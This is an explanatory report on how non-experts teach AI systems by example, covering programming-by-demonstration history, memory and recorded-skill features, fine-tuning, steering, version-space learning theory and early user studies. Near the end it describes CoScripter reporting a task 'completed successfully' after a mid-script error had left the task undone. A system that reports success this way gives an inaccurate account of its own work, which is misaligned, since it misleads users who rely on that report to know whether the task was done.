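# Letting Non-Experts Specify and Correct AI Behavior Through Examples

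## What does it mean to specify AI behavior by example?

Specifying AI behavior by example means showing a system what to do, either by demonstrating the task or by correcting its mistakes, instead of writing down a rule. Suppose a property manager uses an AI assistant to draft replies to tenants, and the drafts run to five paragraphs and open with an apology. She rewrites three of them, cutting each to two sentences and deleting the apology, and expects every later draft to look the same. She hasn't written any code or stated a rule, and she may not even have a rule in mind beyond wanting more replies like the ones she rewrote.

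Each of her rewrites is a correction, which in this report means any example, label, rewritten answer or changed setting that a person uses to alter the system's later behavior. She knows tenants well but has no training in programming or machine learning, which makes her a non-expert for this report's purposes. Whether her corrections work depends on what general rule the system drew from three emails and where that rule is stored, neither of which she can easily see.

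### Programming by demonstration

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how a computer can infer a reusable procedure from a person's worked examples, which they call programming by demonstration. When the person gives only inputs and the desired outputs, it is usually called programming by example, though researchers have often used the two terms interchangeably. The motivation, as Allen Cypher wrote in his introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993), is that knowing how to perform a task on a computer should be enough to create a program for it.

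A macro recorder starts from the same idea but only saves a sequence of keystrokes and clicks and plays it back. Cypher calls such recorders "too literal". For example, a spreadsheet user might record copying cells A1 through A15, which hold this month's sales for each employee. If the department then hires someone and the list extends to A16, the macro leaves out the new person. Relying on screen positions makes the problem worse. If the user records dragging an advertisement onto a backup disk and the icons later move, the macro drags whatever is now in the old position. A programming by demonstration system would replace the coordinates with a description, such as "all the rows above the row labeled Total". Generalization is the step from the recorded action to a description that still identifies the right thing next month. Lieberman, in his *Introduction* to a second collection in 2001,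 called it the central problem of the field.

Early systems differed in whether the user or the program did the generalizing. David Canfield Smith completed Pygmalion, which Cypher counts as the first system of this kind, in 1975. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby explain in *Characterizing PBD Systems* that its user had to foresee and mark every point where the program would branch. SmallStar (1984) had the user pick the right description of an object from a list. Peridot (1987) guessed, then had the user confirm each guess. Eager (1991) detected repetition and highlighted what it predicted the user would do next. Myers notes in *Demonstrational Interfaces* that a system that guesses can propose the wrong action even when the user has made no mistake. Language models also guess, so the property manager can provide three flawless rewrites and still get a bad fourth draft.

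Programming by example was slow to succeed commercially. In his foreword to the 1993 book, Alan Kay traced the idea back to the 1960s and observed that macro recorders were everywhere while programming by example was not. The version most office workers have used is probably Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. It completes a column of text from one or two examples, such as surnames taken from a column of full names. Cypher now writes on his website that large language models have made his dream of end-user programming come true, and that "vibe coding" already exceeds what he had imagined. But vibe coding mostly means describing a program in ordinary words, so its success is stronger evidence for the goal of end-user programming than for demonstration as the way to reach it.

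### Three routes into a language model

A language model receives text and produces text or actions on a computer. An example can change what it produces in three ways. The example can be part of the text the model receives, developers can train the model further on it, or someone can use it to alter the model's internal activity directly. There are several versions of the first method, and they differ considerably in how long the example's effect lasts.

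| Route | What the system keeps | How long it lasts | Which other users it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: example in the prompt | The words themselves | That conversation | None |
| Text: saved memory | A short note | Until the user deletes it | None |
| Text: recorded workflow | Written instructions | Until someone edits or deletes them | Anyone who shares them |
| Fine-tuning | Changed weights | As long as that version of the model runs | Everyone on that version |
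| Activation steering | A direction and a strength | As long as someone applies it | Everyone whose requests run with it on |

An in-context example is one placed in the text that the model reads. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The three rewrites are in the conversation, and the model bases its next draft on them and everything else there. When the manager opens a new conversation, the rewrites are gone unless the product carries something over.

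ChatGPT can bring both saved memories and details from past chats into a new conversation. OpenAI says that saved memories remain until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as the system updates its selection of what is useful. Deleting the chat in which the manager made her corrections does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and OpenAI tells users who want to remove something to also check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

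A stored preference also doesn't always take effect. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's adherence to preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Even after this large gain, users will often have reason to wonder whether the system misunderstood a correction or failed to apply it.

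In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers take pairs of a prompt *x* and a desired reply *y*, and adjust the model's weights θ to make the desired replies more probable, typically by minimizing the sum of −log *p*θ(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs. Afterwards the prompt doesn't need to include the examples. But what the model learned is spread across the same weights that produce the rest of its behavior, so nobody can read it and delete a mistake as they could in a text file. The dependable way to undo the training is to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

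Companies can increasingly do this to their own tools. *Microsoft Unveils GitHub Copilot Desktop App, Frontier Tuning, and AI-Native Developer Tools* (2026) describes a Microsoft service, in private preview, for fine-tuning agents (models that carry out tasks with software) to a company's workflows. Individuals also provide training data, though less deliberately. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". So the manager's rewrites could become both a memory that shapes her later drafts and training data for a future model that other people will use.

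The third route, activation steering, acts on the model while it runs. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A researcher can run the model on a set of long replies and a set of short ones, average one layer's activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *v* that roughly separates "short" from "long". Later, the researcher replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The manager's three original drafts and her three rewrites would already form a tiny contrasting set. She would see at most a slider marked "brevity". The memory and recording features in the consumer products discussed here work through text, so for most non-experts, steering is still something a developer does for them.

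### Products that learn from a recording

Demonstration in the old sense, where a person performs a task while the computer records it, returned to consumer software in late 2025. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list workflow recording for the browser extension under December 18. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, that version is now available only in the extension's older side panel. A broader feature followed in July 2026, when Anthropic began letting subscribers teach its Claude assistant by recording their screen and narrating (Sood, *Forget prompts*, 2026).

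Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes how users on the Pro, Max and Team plans can record their screen, clicks, typing and voice on a Mac for up to about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a "skill", a file of written instructions, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic does not retain the video and audio, but a set of screenshots stays with the task until the user deletes it.

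Two details in those instructions affect how widely a correction applies. Every skill has a description of at most 200 characters, which Claude uses to determine when the skill applies. Whether a lesson about tenants also applies to the manager's letters to contractors may depend on a line or two that she did not write. When a new recording overlaps a skill she already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead of a separate one, so a new demonstration can rewrite an earlier lesson if she clicks "Update" without reading closely.

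OpenAI's *Record & Replay* offers much the same thing on the Mac through Codex, the company's coding agent, though it was not available at first in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Codex drafts a skill that describes when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. It then reads that skill as context in later sessions. With Microsoft's Skill Recorder, according to the trade publication Cloud Wars, GitHub Copilot reconstructs the user's overall intent and an ordered list of steps, which the user reviews and edits before the tool produces a skill or a scheduled automation. Google's Chrome browser also has Skills, which Ismail (2026) announced in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome*, but these are saved prompts that the user has written, with no demonstration involved.

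The readable draft is a real advance. Cypher and colleagues conceded in 1993 that their systems were weak at showing users the programs they had made, and a property manager can check a page of plain English more easily than anything available then. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to users suggests that another problem Cypher described remains. A recording shows which branch a person took, but almost never why. OpenAI tells people to review the skill and spell out "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions and decision points. Anthropic recommends talking while recording, because the screen alone doesn't show why someone skips a step or picks one option over another.

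Recorded demonstrations help a language model when the verbal request is vague. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks, with and without a written-out demonstration. On the 43 loosely worded tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the model passed 76.7% with no demonstration. With a flat list of the recorded actions, it passed 86.0%, a difference that chance could explain. With the same actions grouped under named subgoals, it passed 90.7%. On the 42 precisely worded tasks, no format made a significant difference.

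That fits the old argument for showing over telling, but the evidence is narrower than it first looks. Each demonstration showed the same task that the model then had to perform, and the scoring accepted any reasonable outcome. If the request was to make a title and subtitle consistent, any shared size and weight would pass, whatever the demonstrator preferred. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can follow a demonstration, not whether it can carry one person's preference over to a new case, which is harder.

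*Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) looked at reuse more directly, turning 350 recorded desktop demonstrations into skills and giving them to four models. With the skills, the models' average scores were 4.67 to 10.54 points higher on one benchmark of computer tasks and 3.11 to 7.50 points higher on another than without them. These are useful gains in completing tasks, but completing a task is again not quite the same as doing it the way a particular person wanted.

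### Whose correction, and for whom?

An overseer is a person whose judgments are supposed to direct or correct an AI system's behavior. The property manager adjusting her own assistant is one kind. She reads most of the drafts, bears most of the consequences of a bad lesson, and can delete the lesson when she notices it.

A domain specialist who adjusts a workplace tool by example may also change how it works for colleagues. An experienced insurance clerk, for instance, might record how to process a claim and turn the recording into a skill. In ChatGPT's business workspaces, OpenAI lets administrators give members permission to share skills, publish them to the whole workspace, and install them for colleagues so that they run automatically. The clerk may understand claims better than anyone else there, but her colleagues never saw the demonstration, and some may not know there was one. If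 she recorded a claim with no police report, her colleagues will be the first to see how the skill handles a claim that has one.

Members of the public also train shared models through their feedback, often without thinking of it as teaching. They are overseers only in a limited sense. Each correction is one of a vast number, and the developer decides how to use it. The people giving feedback have no draft to approve, and any effect appears in a later model that other people use. OpenAI does not train on content from its business and education customers by default, so the people whose feedback shapes its shared models are disproportionately private users.

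For all of these people, the first question is whether the correction teaches what they meant. Cypher's introduction gives an example of why it might not. A user selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in an email, and Cypher lists five things the user could have meant, from "the subject of this message" to "every subject about next week's meeting". The manager's three rewrites are ambiguous in the same way. She may have wanted all replies to be short, or only replies to routine requests, and the difference will matter when a tenant reports a smell of gas.

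The second question is whether the person can foresee what else the correction changes. A system might learn "two sentences, no apology" exactly as she intended, but also stop asking tenants for the details that a repair crew needs. She would be looking at the length of the drafts, which is now right, and would have no particular reason to check whether they still ask for those details.

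## Why do a few examples leave the intended rule undecided?

A set of examples is ambiguous when several different rules fit all of them, as with the property manager's three rewrites. Nobody could list every rule that fits three real emails, so the problem is easier to see in a case with only a few possible rules.

Suppose a moderator on a news site wants to teach a filter to remove insulting comments. The filter checks each comment for three features: an insult, profanity, and a mention of politics. Every rule it can learn has the form "remove a comment if every feature in set S is present". Three features make eight possible sets, and therefore eight rules. If S contains all three features, the filter removes only comments that have all three. If S is empty, it removes every comment, because no feature is required. The moderator wants the rule in which S contains only "insult".

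The version space is the set of candidate rules that still fit every example seen so far. The learner starts with all eight rules and crosses out any that gets an example wrong. The idea comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes a text editor built on it.

| Comment contains | Moderator's decision | Sets S that still fit | Rules left |
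|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, profanity, politics | Remove | All of them | 8 |
| Insult, profanity | Remove | Empty; insult; profanity; insult + profanity | 4 |
| Profanity, politics | Keep | Insult; insult + profanity | 2 |
| Insult | Remove | Insult | 1 |

The first example, a comment that is offensive in every way, teaches the filter nothing because all eight rules remove it. The second example eliminates the four rules that require politics. The third eliminates the two that would remove a comment with no insult, and the fourth eliminates the rule that also requires profanity.

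The rule "remove everything" fits the moderator's examples until the third, which is a comment she keeps. A removed comment can only eliminate rules that would have kept it, so "remove everything" would still fit after she removed a thousand insulting comments. Only a comment she keeps can eliminate that rule, or any other rule broader than the one she intends. Similarly, if the property manager only ever shortens replies, her examples can't eliminate "shorten every reply", because none of them shows a reply that ought to stay long.

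Limiting the filter to eight rules is already a large assumption. Three yes/no features make eight kinds of comment, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to decide which kinds to remove. If the filter considered all 256, the first two examples would leave 64, and exactly half of those would remove a comment containing only profanity. This would stay true until the moderator labeled a comment of exactly that kind. So a learner that excludes no rules in advance and prefers none over others can't generalize at all. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* describes two ways around this. One is to restrict the rules the learner can express, as the filter does. The other is to allow any rule but prefer some to others, as decision-tree learners do when they favor smaller trees.

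### What the learner assumes about the teacher

When the filter has seen only the first two examples, four rules fit. If a new comment then arrives with profanity but no insult or politics, should the filter remove it?

Two of the four rules would remove the new comment. If the filter initially assigned every rule the same probability, and treats the examples as arbitrary comments that the moderator happened to label, each of the four now has a probability of 1/4, so the probability that the new comment should be removed is 1/2.

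The filter could instead assume that someone drew the two examples at random from the comments the moderator wants removed. Psychologists call this strong sampling, and they call the first assumption weak sampling. Under strong sampling, a broad rule is a worse explanation because it would have allowed many other examples. If all eight kinds of comment are equally common, the chance of drawing these two examples under "remove everything" is 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64. "Remove insults" covers four kinds, so the chance is 1/16, or 4/64, and it is the same for "remove profanity". "Remove comments with both" covers only two kinds, so the chance is 1/4, or 16/64.

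These weights add up to 25/64. The two rules that would remove the new comment are "remove everything" and "remove profanity", with weights of 1/64 and 4/64, so the probability of removal is 5/25, or 0.20. The examples and the list of rules haven't changed, so the drop from 0.50 to 0.20 is due entirely to an assumption about where the examples came from.

If a rule *h* covers |*h*| equally common kinds of comment, *n* examples that fit it give it a weight of (1/|*h*|)ⁿ. Narrower rules therefore get more weight, and their advantage grows with every example. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) call this the "size principle" in their Bayesian account of generalization, *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*. If *n* removed comments all contain an insult and profanity, and at least one contains no politics, the chance of removing a profanity-only comment is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 0.11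 after three examples and 0.03 after five. The probability of the rule "remove everything" drops from 0.25 under weak sampling to 0.04 after two examples, but it never reaches zero.

The filter has moved away from what the moderator wants. It now gives a probability of 0.64 to "remove comments with both an insult and profanity" and only 0.16 to "remove insults", down from 0.25 under weak sampling. If she took her examples from the top of a complaints queue, where the worst comments tend to be offensive in several ways at once, the profanity is a result of where she found the examples rather than of her rule. More examples from the same queue would make the filter more confident in the wrong rule.

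A third possibility is that she chose the examples to help the learner. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modeled which examples a teacher should choose in this situation and what a learner should infer from that choice. Their model fit people's behavior well in three experiments, on rule-based, prototype and causally structured concepts.

Suppose the moderator shows the filter one removed comment, which contains an insult and profanity. The filter's probability of removing a comment with only profanity is 0.50 if it assumes the example was chosen arbitrarily and 0.33 if it assumes a random draw. It could instead assume that she prefers comments that fit few rules, choosing each with a probability inversely proportional to the number of rules it fits. A comment with only an insult fits two rules, while one that adds profanity fits four.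 A teacher who meant "remove insults" would therefore have been twice as likely to show the plain insult, so her choice of the other comment is evidence against that rule, and the probability falls to 0.25. If the filter also assumes that she is allowing for its reasoning, and that she knows it is allowing for hers, the probability keeps falling toward zero. Eventually the filter treats the features of the comment as exactly the features of the rule. A moderator who understood this could teach her rule with one plain insult, but if she didn't understand it, the filter would make every incidental feature of her example part of the rule.

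Neither assumption reliably describes what people do. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) looked at people teaching regular expressions (patterns for matching text) by giving strings that did or didn't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, so they were not independent draws, and their order carried information. An algorithm designed for those clusters could learn more easily from them, but one that assumed random draws would be wrong about how the examples arose.

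All of these filters classify the moderator's examples correctly. They classify the next comment differently because they choose differently among the rules that fit, and neither the examples nor a filter's results on them show her how it chooses. Language models also favor some rules over others because of their training. In any such system, the teacher supplies the examples, but somebody else, usually the designer, has already decided how the system chooses among the rules that fit them.

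### Can removed comments ever be enough?

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a result about learning languages from positive examples only. In his setting, a positive example is a grammatical sentence, and the learner never hears that a sentence is wrong. For the filter, a positive example is a removed comment. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a general version of the argument that is easy to apply to the filter.

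Suppose a different filter has to choose among the rules "remove every comment of up to *n* words", for every whole number *n*, and the rule "remove every comment". The moderator shows it only removed comments. If the filter always guesses the lowest word limit that fits the examples, and her rule is actually "remove every comment", it will keep raising its guess as longer comments turn up and will never settle. If the filter instead switches at some point to guessing that there is no limit, it will be wrong whenever there is a limit and her examples have already reached it.

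Gold's theorem shows that even a cleverer strategy can't learn all of these rules. Suppose we show the filter one-word comments until it guesses a limit of one word. If it never does, it has failed to learn that rule. Once it does, we add two-word comments until it guesses a limit of two, and so on. Either the filter gets stuck at some limit and can't learn the next one, or it changes its guess forever and can't learn "remove every comment".

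The conditions matter, because people often quote the theorem without them:

- The possible rules include an infinite chain, each covering everything the previous one covers and more, plus one rule that covers exactly what the whole chain covers.
- The learner sees only positive examples. They can come in any order, with repeats, as long as every one appears eventually.
- Success means settling on exactly the right rule after some finite number of examples and never changing again. There is no deadline.

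The original filter, with its eight rules, doesn't meet the first condition, and it can learn from removals alone by guessing the narrowest rule that fits. Once it has seen a plain insult removed, it will guess "remove insults" and keep that guess. "Remove everything" still fits every example, and the filter avoids it only because it chooses the narrowest rule. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when this kind of learning is possible in general, a result summarized in the encyclopedia entry *Language identification in the limit*. Roughly, each rule needs a finite "tell-tale" set of positive examples that no narrower rule in the list covers. For "remove insults", one plain insult is enough.

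Johnson also corrects several misreadings of the theorem. It concerns how the possible rules relate to each other, not how complicated any single rule is. It applies to every learner, including those with built-in preferences or limited memory. Under these conditions, a learner can't identify the right rule by noticing that a certain kind of example never appears, but explicit negative examples can make this possible. For the word-limit filter, one kept comment would rule out "remove every comment" and set an upper bound on the limit.

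The theorem probably matters less to someone correcting an AI system than its fame suggests. Johnson argues that it says little about how children learn language, because it demands success on every possible sequence of examples, however strange, while allowing unlimited time. The property manager's situation is nearly the reverse, since her emails are fairly ordinary but she will stop after three. Johnson also makes a simpler point that fits her better. If the learner must be right by the *n*th example, two overlapping rules are enough to make it fail, because the first *n* examples might all come from the overlap. This argument needs no infinite chain, and it applies to three routine emails.

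### How few examples could be enough?

A teacher could avoid this ambiguity by choosing examples that fit only the intended rule. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how much good choices can help. Each rule in a list has a smallest set of labeled examples that fits it and no other rule in the list. The teaching dimension of the list is the size of the largest of these sets.

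For rules like the filter's, they proved that the number is min(*r* + 1, *n*), where *r* is the number of features the rule requires and *n* is the total number of features. "Remove insults" requires one feature out of three, so two examples are enough: a removed comment that contains only an insult, and a kept comment that contains profanity and politics but no insult. These are the last two rows of the table, so the moderator could have skipped the first two. The number would still be two if the filter tracked a hundred features.

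Examples that arrive at random carry a much weaker guarantee. Lau and colleagues quote a standard bound showing that, with |*H*| possible rules, (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) random labeled examples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that every rule consistent with them errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. For eight rules, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, the bound is 51 comments. This is a worst-case figure, and many sequences would need fewer, but it gives some idea of how much a well-chosen pair helps.

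A teaching set also makes the learner's hidden preferences irrelevant, because only one rule fits the examples and a cautious filter and a bold one must end up with the same rule. Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner that sticks to rules that fit the examples, which also prevents teacher and learner from using the choice of examples as a private code.

But this guarantee depends on the intended rule being in the list, on every label being right, and on the teacher knowing what else is in the list. The last requirement is the hardest for a non-expert, because small changes to the list can greatly change how many examples are needed. If the filter can also learn rules that require a feature to be absent, such as "remove insults that don't mention politics", then "remove insults" needs three examples instead of two. Goldman and Kearns also give an extreme case, in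 which the list contains "remove everything" and, for each possible comment, a rule that removes everything except that comment. To teach "remove everything", the moderator would have to show the filter every possible comment. If the list didn't include that rule, one example would be enough to teach any of the others.

Even a teacher who has the full list of rules may struggle to find the best examples. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest teaching set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A greedy method, which always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rules, finds a set within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. The moderator can't use this method if she doesn't know which rules remain.

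### How SMARTedit kept track of the possibilities

The same problem arises in SMARTedit, Lau and colleagues' text editor, with far more than eight rules. The editor's state consists of the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and the selection. Each user action is an example of a function from the state before it to the state after it. If a user moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6, she might mean "go to the next line" or "go to line 6", and the version space contains both.

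The system can't list every possible editing program, so it builds large version spaces out of small ones using three operations:

- A union pools different kinds of explanation. The cursor's new position might be a particular row and column, or the place just after a certain piece of text.
- A join combines version spaces, for example to put steps in sequence, so a two-step program is a pair of functions with one from each step's version space.
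- A transform adapts a general-purpose version space to a particular job. "Add a constant to a whole number" can become "move down by a fixed number of rows".

Most of the space savings come from the join, which combines functions for separate steps into programs. If a thousand functions fit the first step and a thousand fit the second, a million programs fit the pair, but the system only has to store the two thousand functions as long as it can check each step separately. For text searches, it also saves space by storing only the longest and shortest search strings that could explain what the user did, since the others lie between them.

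The user still needs one answer, so SMARTedit gives each remaining hypothesis a probability and shows the most likely result. The ranking matters a lot in one of the paper's examples, where a user wants to delete the hidden notes in a web page's source code. She moves the cursor to the first note, which happens to come right after the word "sample", and deletes it. The hypotheses for the cursor movement include "go to row 4, column 21", "go forward 42 characters", "go to just after *sample*", "go to just after *ample*" and "go to just before the four characters that open a note".

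SMARTedit's first guess, with a probability of 36%, was to move the cursor to just after "ample", which put it at the end of the word "example" in the next paragraph. The correct destination came second, at 26%. The designers had decided from their observations that search strings of exactly five characters were the most likely, which favored "ample" over the correct string of four characters. The user could see the guess and ask for another, but she could not have learned about the five-character preference from her demonstration. Once she picked the right destination, the system dropped the "ample" hypothesis, and its guess on the third note was correct, with a probability of 93%.

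Preferences like this one also made the system useful. It learned 18 of 30 editing tasks from one or two demonstrations, well enough to do the rest of the file correctly. One of the paper's authors gave the demonstrations, so the figure shows what the method can do with a skilled teacher. The worst result came from a task that converted an array of numbers. After two demonstrations, the program was right on items 3 through 18. Item 19 crossed a row boundary, where two hypotheses gave different results for the first time, and the system had ranked the wrong one higher. By the paper's measure, the task needed 19 examples, but it would have needed only three if the row-boundary item had come earlier.

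### Why one mistake can empty the version space

SMARTedit compares only the states before and after an action, so it tolerates slips that the user corrects along the way, such as a typo or overshooting with the cursor. But the finished example must be correct, because a wrong one eliminates the rule that the user intends, and no later example can restore it.

In the comment filter, a mistaken click can go unnoticed for a while. Suppose the moderator has removed the first two comments in the table and then accidentally clicks "keep" on a plain insult. That eliminates "remove everything" and "remove insults", leaving two wrong rules, "remove profanity" and "remove comments with both". Next she correctly keeps the comment with profanity and politics, which eliminates "remove profanity". Only one rule is left, so the filter appears to have finished learning, even though that rule is wrong. When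 she later removes a plain insult, she eliminates the last rule and the version space is empty.

The same thing can happen when the teacher makes no mistake but wants a rule that isn't on the filter's list. Say she wants to remove any comment with an insult or profanity. She removes a comment with only an insult, then one with only profanity. The only rule on the list that fits both is "remove everything", so the first comment she keeps will rule that out too and leave the version space empty.

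*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) describes how SMARTedit stopped making predictions when the user gave a mistaken example or intended something the system couldn't express. The user then had to start again, which would confuse anyone who didn't know how the algorithm worked. The same could happen if the user confirmed a wrong guess by stepping past it, and there was no multi-level undo.

Lau and colleagues suggested, but left for future work, making a rule that conflicts with an example less likely instead of deleting it. Suppose the comment filter assumes that one label in ten is wrong. After the moderator's accidental "keep" and the two correct decisions that followed, "remove insults" would be tied with "remove comments with both", since each conflicts with one example. If she removed one more plain insult, her intended rule would be nine times as likely as its nearest rivals. But correct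 counterexamples would also count for less. A single kept comment would no longer eliminate "remove everything", only make it nine times less likely relative to the rules that fit that label.

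## What went wrong when people taught computers by demonstration?

We can work out by logic alone that three examples can fit several rules, but researchers have had to watch people use real systems to learn how often this causes problems, and what else does. They have done so since about 1990, mostly in small studies of seven to thirty people. Some of the worst failures they saw came after the system had made its guess, when a person had to decide whether to trust it.

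### Handing over control

*Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes a program that ran in the background on a Macintosh and looked for repetition in the user's actions. In an example from Cypher's later book chapter on Eager, a user is making a numbered list of the subjects of her messages. She copies the first subject, types "1." on the list and pastes the subject after it, then does the same for the second message. When she opens the third, an icon appears and the subject line turns green, because Eager predicts that she will select it next. If she selects something else, Eager revises its program. Once the predictions look right, she clicks the icon and Eager finishes the list.

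Cypher called this display "anticipation". It shows the user one instance of a rule rather than its general form, such as "select button *i*", which he thought people would find hard to follow. She can check the program just by carrying on with her work.

He gave seven people three repetitive tasks each and told them nothing about Eager. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when someone varied the steps or went too far and backed up. Six of the seven eventually clicked the icon. One of them said, "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do."

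But Cypher found it most striking that all the participants were uncomfortable when Eager took over. (Presumably he meant the six who let it, since the seventh did everything by hand.) In response, he made Eager save a copy of any data it was about to change and added a mode in which it paused for confirmation before each action. Neither of his accounts reports a test of whether these changes helped.

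Despite their discomfort, three of the six clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, before they could have learned much from the green highlights. Some participants hadn't realized that the icon and the highlights were related.

Even a user who followed every highlight couldn't tell when the program would stop. Cypher imagines a user who wants to delete all the documents in a folder, but the system goes on to delete every document on the disk. Under either rule, the system would highlight the same documents until the folder was empty, so she couldn't tell from correct highlights which rule it had learned. Eager reduced this risk by stopping at the end of the smallest container, in this case the folder.

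### Features that people don't think to mention

Eager never asked the user a question. Maulsby, in *The Turvy Experience*, describes a 1990 experiment with a learner that did. "Turvy" was a researcher hidden behind a screen, who followed rules about what a program could plausibly infer and which phrases it could recognize. The participants knew that a person was playing the part. Four people took part in the pilot and eight in the main experiment: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. (In a later account, Maulsby and Witten (1997), in *Teaching Agents to Learn*, give the second number as seven.)

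They taught Turvy up to six ways of reformatting a bibliography. Turvy could detect things like punctuation, capital letters and italics, but had no concept of a surname or a title. Some tasks were still easy. Journal titles were underlined and book titles were bold, so one silent demonstration was enough to teach Turvy to italicize journal titles.

It was harder to teach Turvy to make a heading from the first author's surname and the last two digits of the year. A participant called Kate demonstrated on the first entry by copying the surname and typing "88". Turvy treated 88 as fixed text and proposed typing it again for the next entry. It had also learned that the surname was the word before the first colon, which picks out the wrong person when an entry has several authors. When it reached Kurt van Lehn, it selected only "Lehn". Kate corrected it, and when Turvy asked why she had selected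 two words, she said that they made up his last name. Her explanation was correct, but Turvy couldn't use it because it didn't know what a name was. Turvy asked whether it should look for the exact word "van", and she hesitantly answered, "In this case, yes."

That rule would fail on the next author with a "de" or "von" in the name. Maulsby had planned for Turvy to suggest "van" instead of the more useful "lowercase word", so that people would explain more. In the 1997 account, Turvy does suggest "lowercase word" to a participant called Pam, who hesitates and then says yes, as Kate did. Both suggestions fit the name on the screen, and Kate and Pam may have meant little more than that when they agreed.

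Participants usually didn't know what to say when Turvy asked what was different about a case. They almost never pointed at anything except the text they were about to edit. In the pilot, when Turvy pointed to the colon after an author's name and asked whether it was important, people thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake. As *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992) puts it, such agents "cannot expect users to point to or identify critical features without prompting". The best prompt was a guess. When Turvy proposed a feature, participants almost always replied with the correct one, even if Turvy had proposed a different one.

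These people knew what a surname was, but not which marks on the page the learner could use to find one. They picked this up by listening to Turvy, and over the session they gradually replaced "the author's name" with phrases like "the word before a colon".

All eight participants said they would use Turvy if it were real, but thought it would be foolhardy to leave it unsupervised. They liked being able to deal with special cases as they came up. The three quietest participants, all programmers, tended to tell Turvy to skip a difficult case instead of explaining it, which completes the task but leaves the rule unchanged. One person in the pilot refused to work with Turvy, believing that a user would have to anticipate every special case, as in ordinary programming.

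Maulsby warned that a human playing a computer can easily be cleverer than the computer would be. Maulsby and Witten later built the learning part as a real program, Cima, which achieved 95% of Turvy's predictive accuracy on the same kind of bibliography task. But they tested it on transcripts of the Turvy sessions, so the result is weak evidence of how well people could teach Cima themselves.

### Errors that nobody noticed

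Familiar, a later system, worked inside ordinary Macintosh applications. *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration* (Paynter, 2000) tested it with ten students and recent graduates, four of them novices, on two jobs that were tedious by hand. In one, they copied a printed calendar into a spreadsheet, filling more than 200 cells. In the other, they downloaded 63 images from a server, converted each to a different format, uploaded the results and deleted the leftover copies. That took about 15 actions per image, or more than 900 in all. Familiar displayed each predicted action in AppleScript, Apple's English-like scripting language, and the user accepted it or demonstrated again.

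In one round, Paynter barred the participants from selecting many items at once, so they had to use Familiar or do everything by hand. All of them chose Familiar and automated some of the repetition. Paynter reasonably concluded that ordinary users can do this.

One participant, however, accepted a wrong prediction while automating the uploads, and the resulting program uploaded the same file sixty times. He made the same mistake in the next round and, according to Paynter, never found out about either. He was in a hurry, had little experience with computers and trusted Familiar too readily. He was also one of only two participants who didn't say afterward that they understood the AppleScript. Familiar had shown him what it was about to do in something close to English, but he accepted it without really being able to read it.

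Lau saw a similar problem in CoScripter, an IBM system that recorded tasks on websites, such as searching for houses, as plain-language steps that people could share. The steps had no formal grammar, so CoScripter had to guess which action each one meant. A wrong guess in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong. CoScripter would then report success, even though it had made a mistake several steps earlier and had not done the task. Lau wrote that few users watched closely enough to notice.

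The message was true in a narrow sense, since CoScripter had reached the end of its list, but users took "completed successfully" to refer to their task. A system that has the wrong interpretation of a task can't check whether the result is what the user wanted, because it would be checking against that same interpretation.

### Models that only retraining could fix

Lau's group also built Sheepdog, which learned to repair Windows computers from recordings of experts at work. For example, several experts might each fix a laptop's network settings in a different office, and Sheepdog would combine their recordings into one procedure meant to work whatever the laptop's initial settings were. It stored the procedure as a probabilistic model, in which the next action depended on what was on the screen.

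Nobody could read this model, so an administrator had to run a procedure to find out what it would do. If it did the wrong thing, the only remedy was to record another demonstration and retrain the model on the larger set. Even an administrator who could see which step was wrong could not edit it directly, and retraining could in principle change other steps as well.

The administrators worried that a procedure they had made and sent to a client might accidentally wipe the client's hard disk. Lau commented that 99% accuracy might sound good enough, but users would quickly lose faith in a system if the remaining 1% could be destructive. The 99% is an illustration, not a measurement of Sheepdog. If it applied to each step independently, a 20-step procedure would go entirely right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

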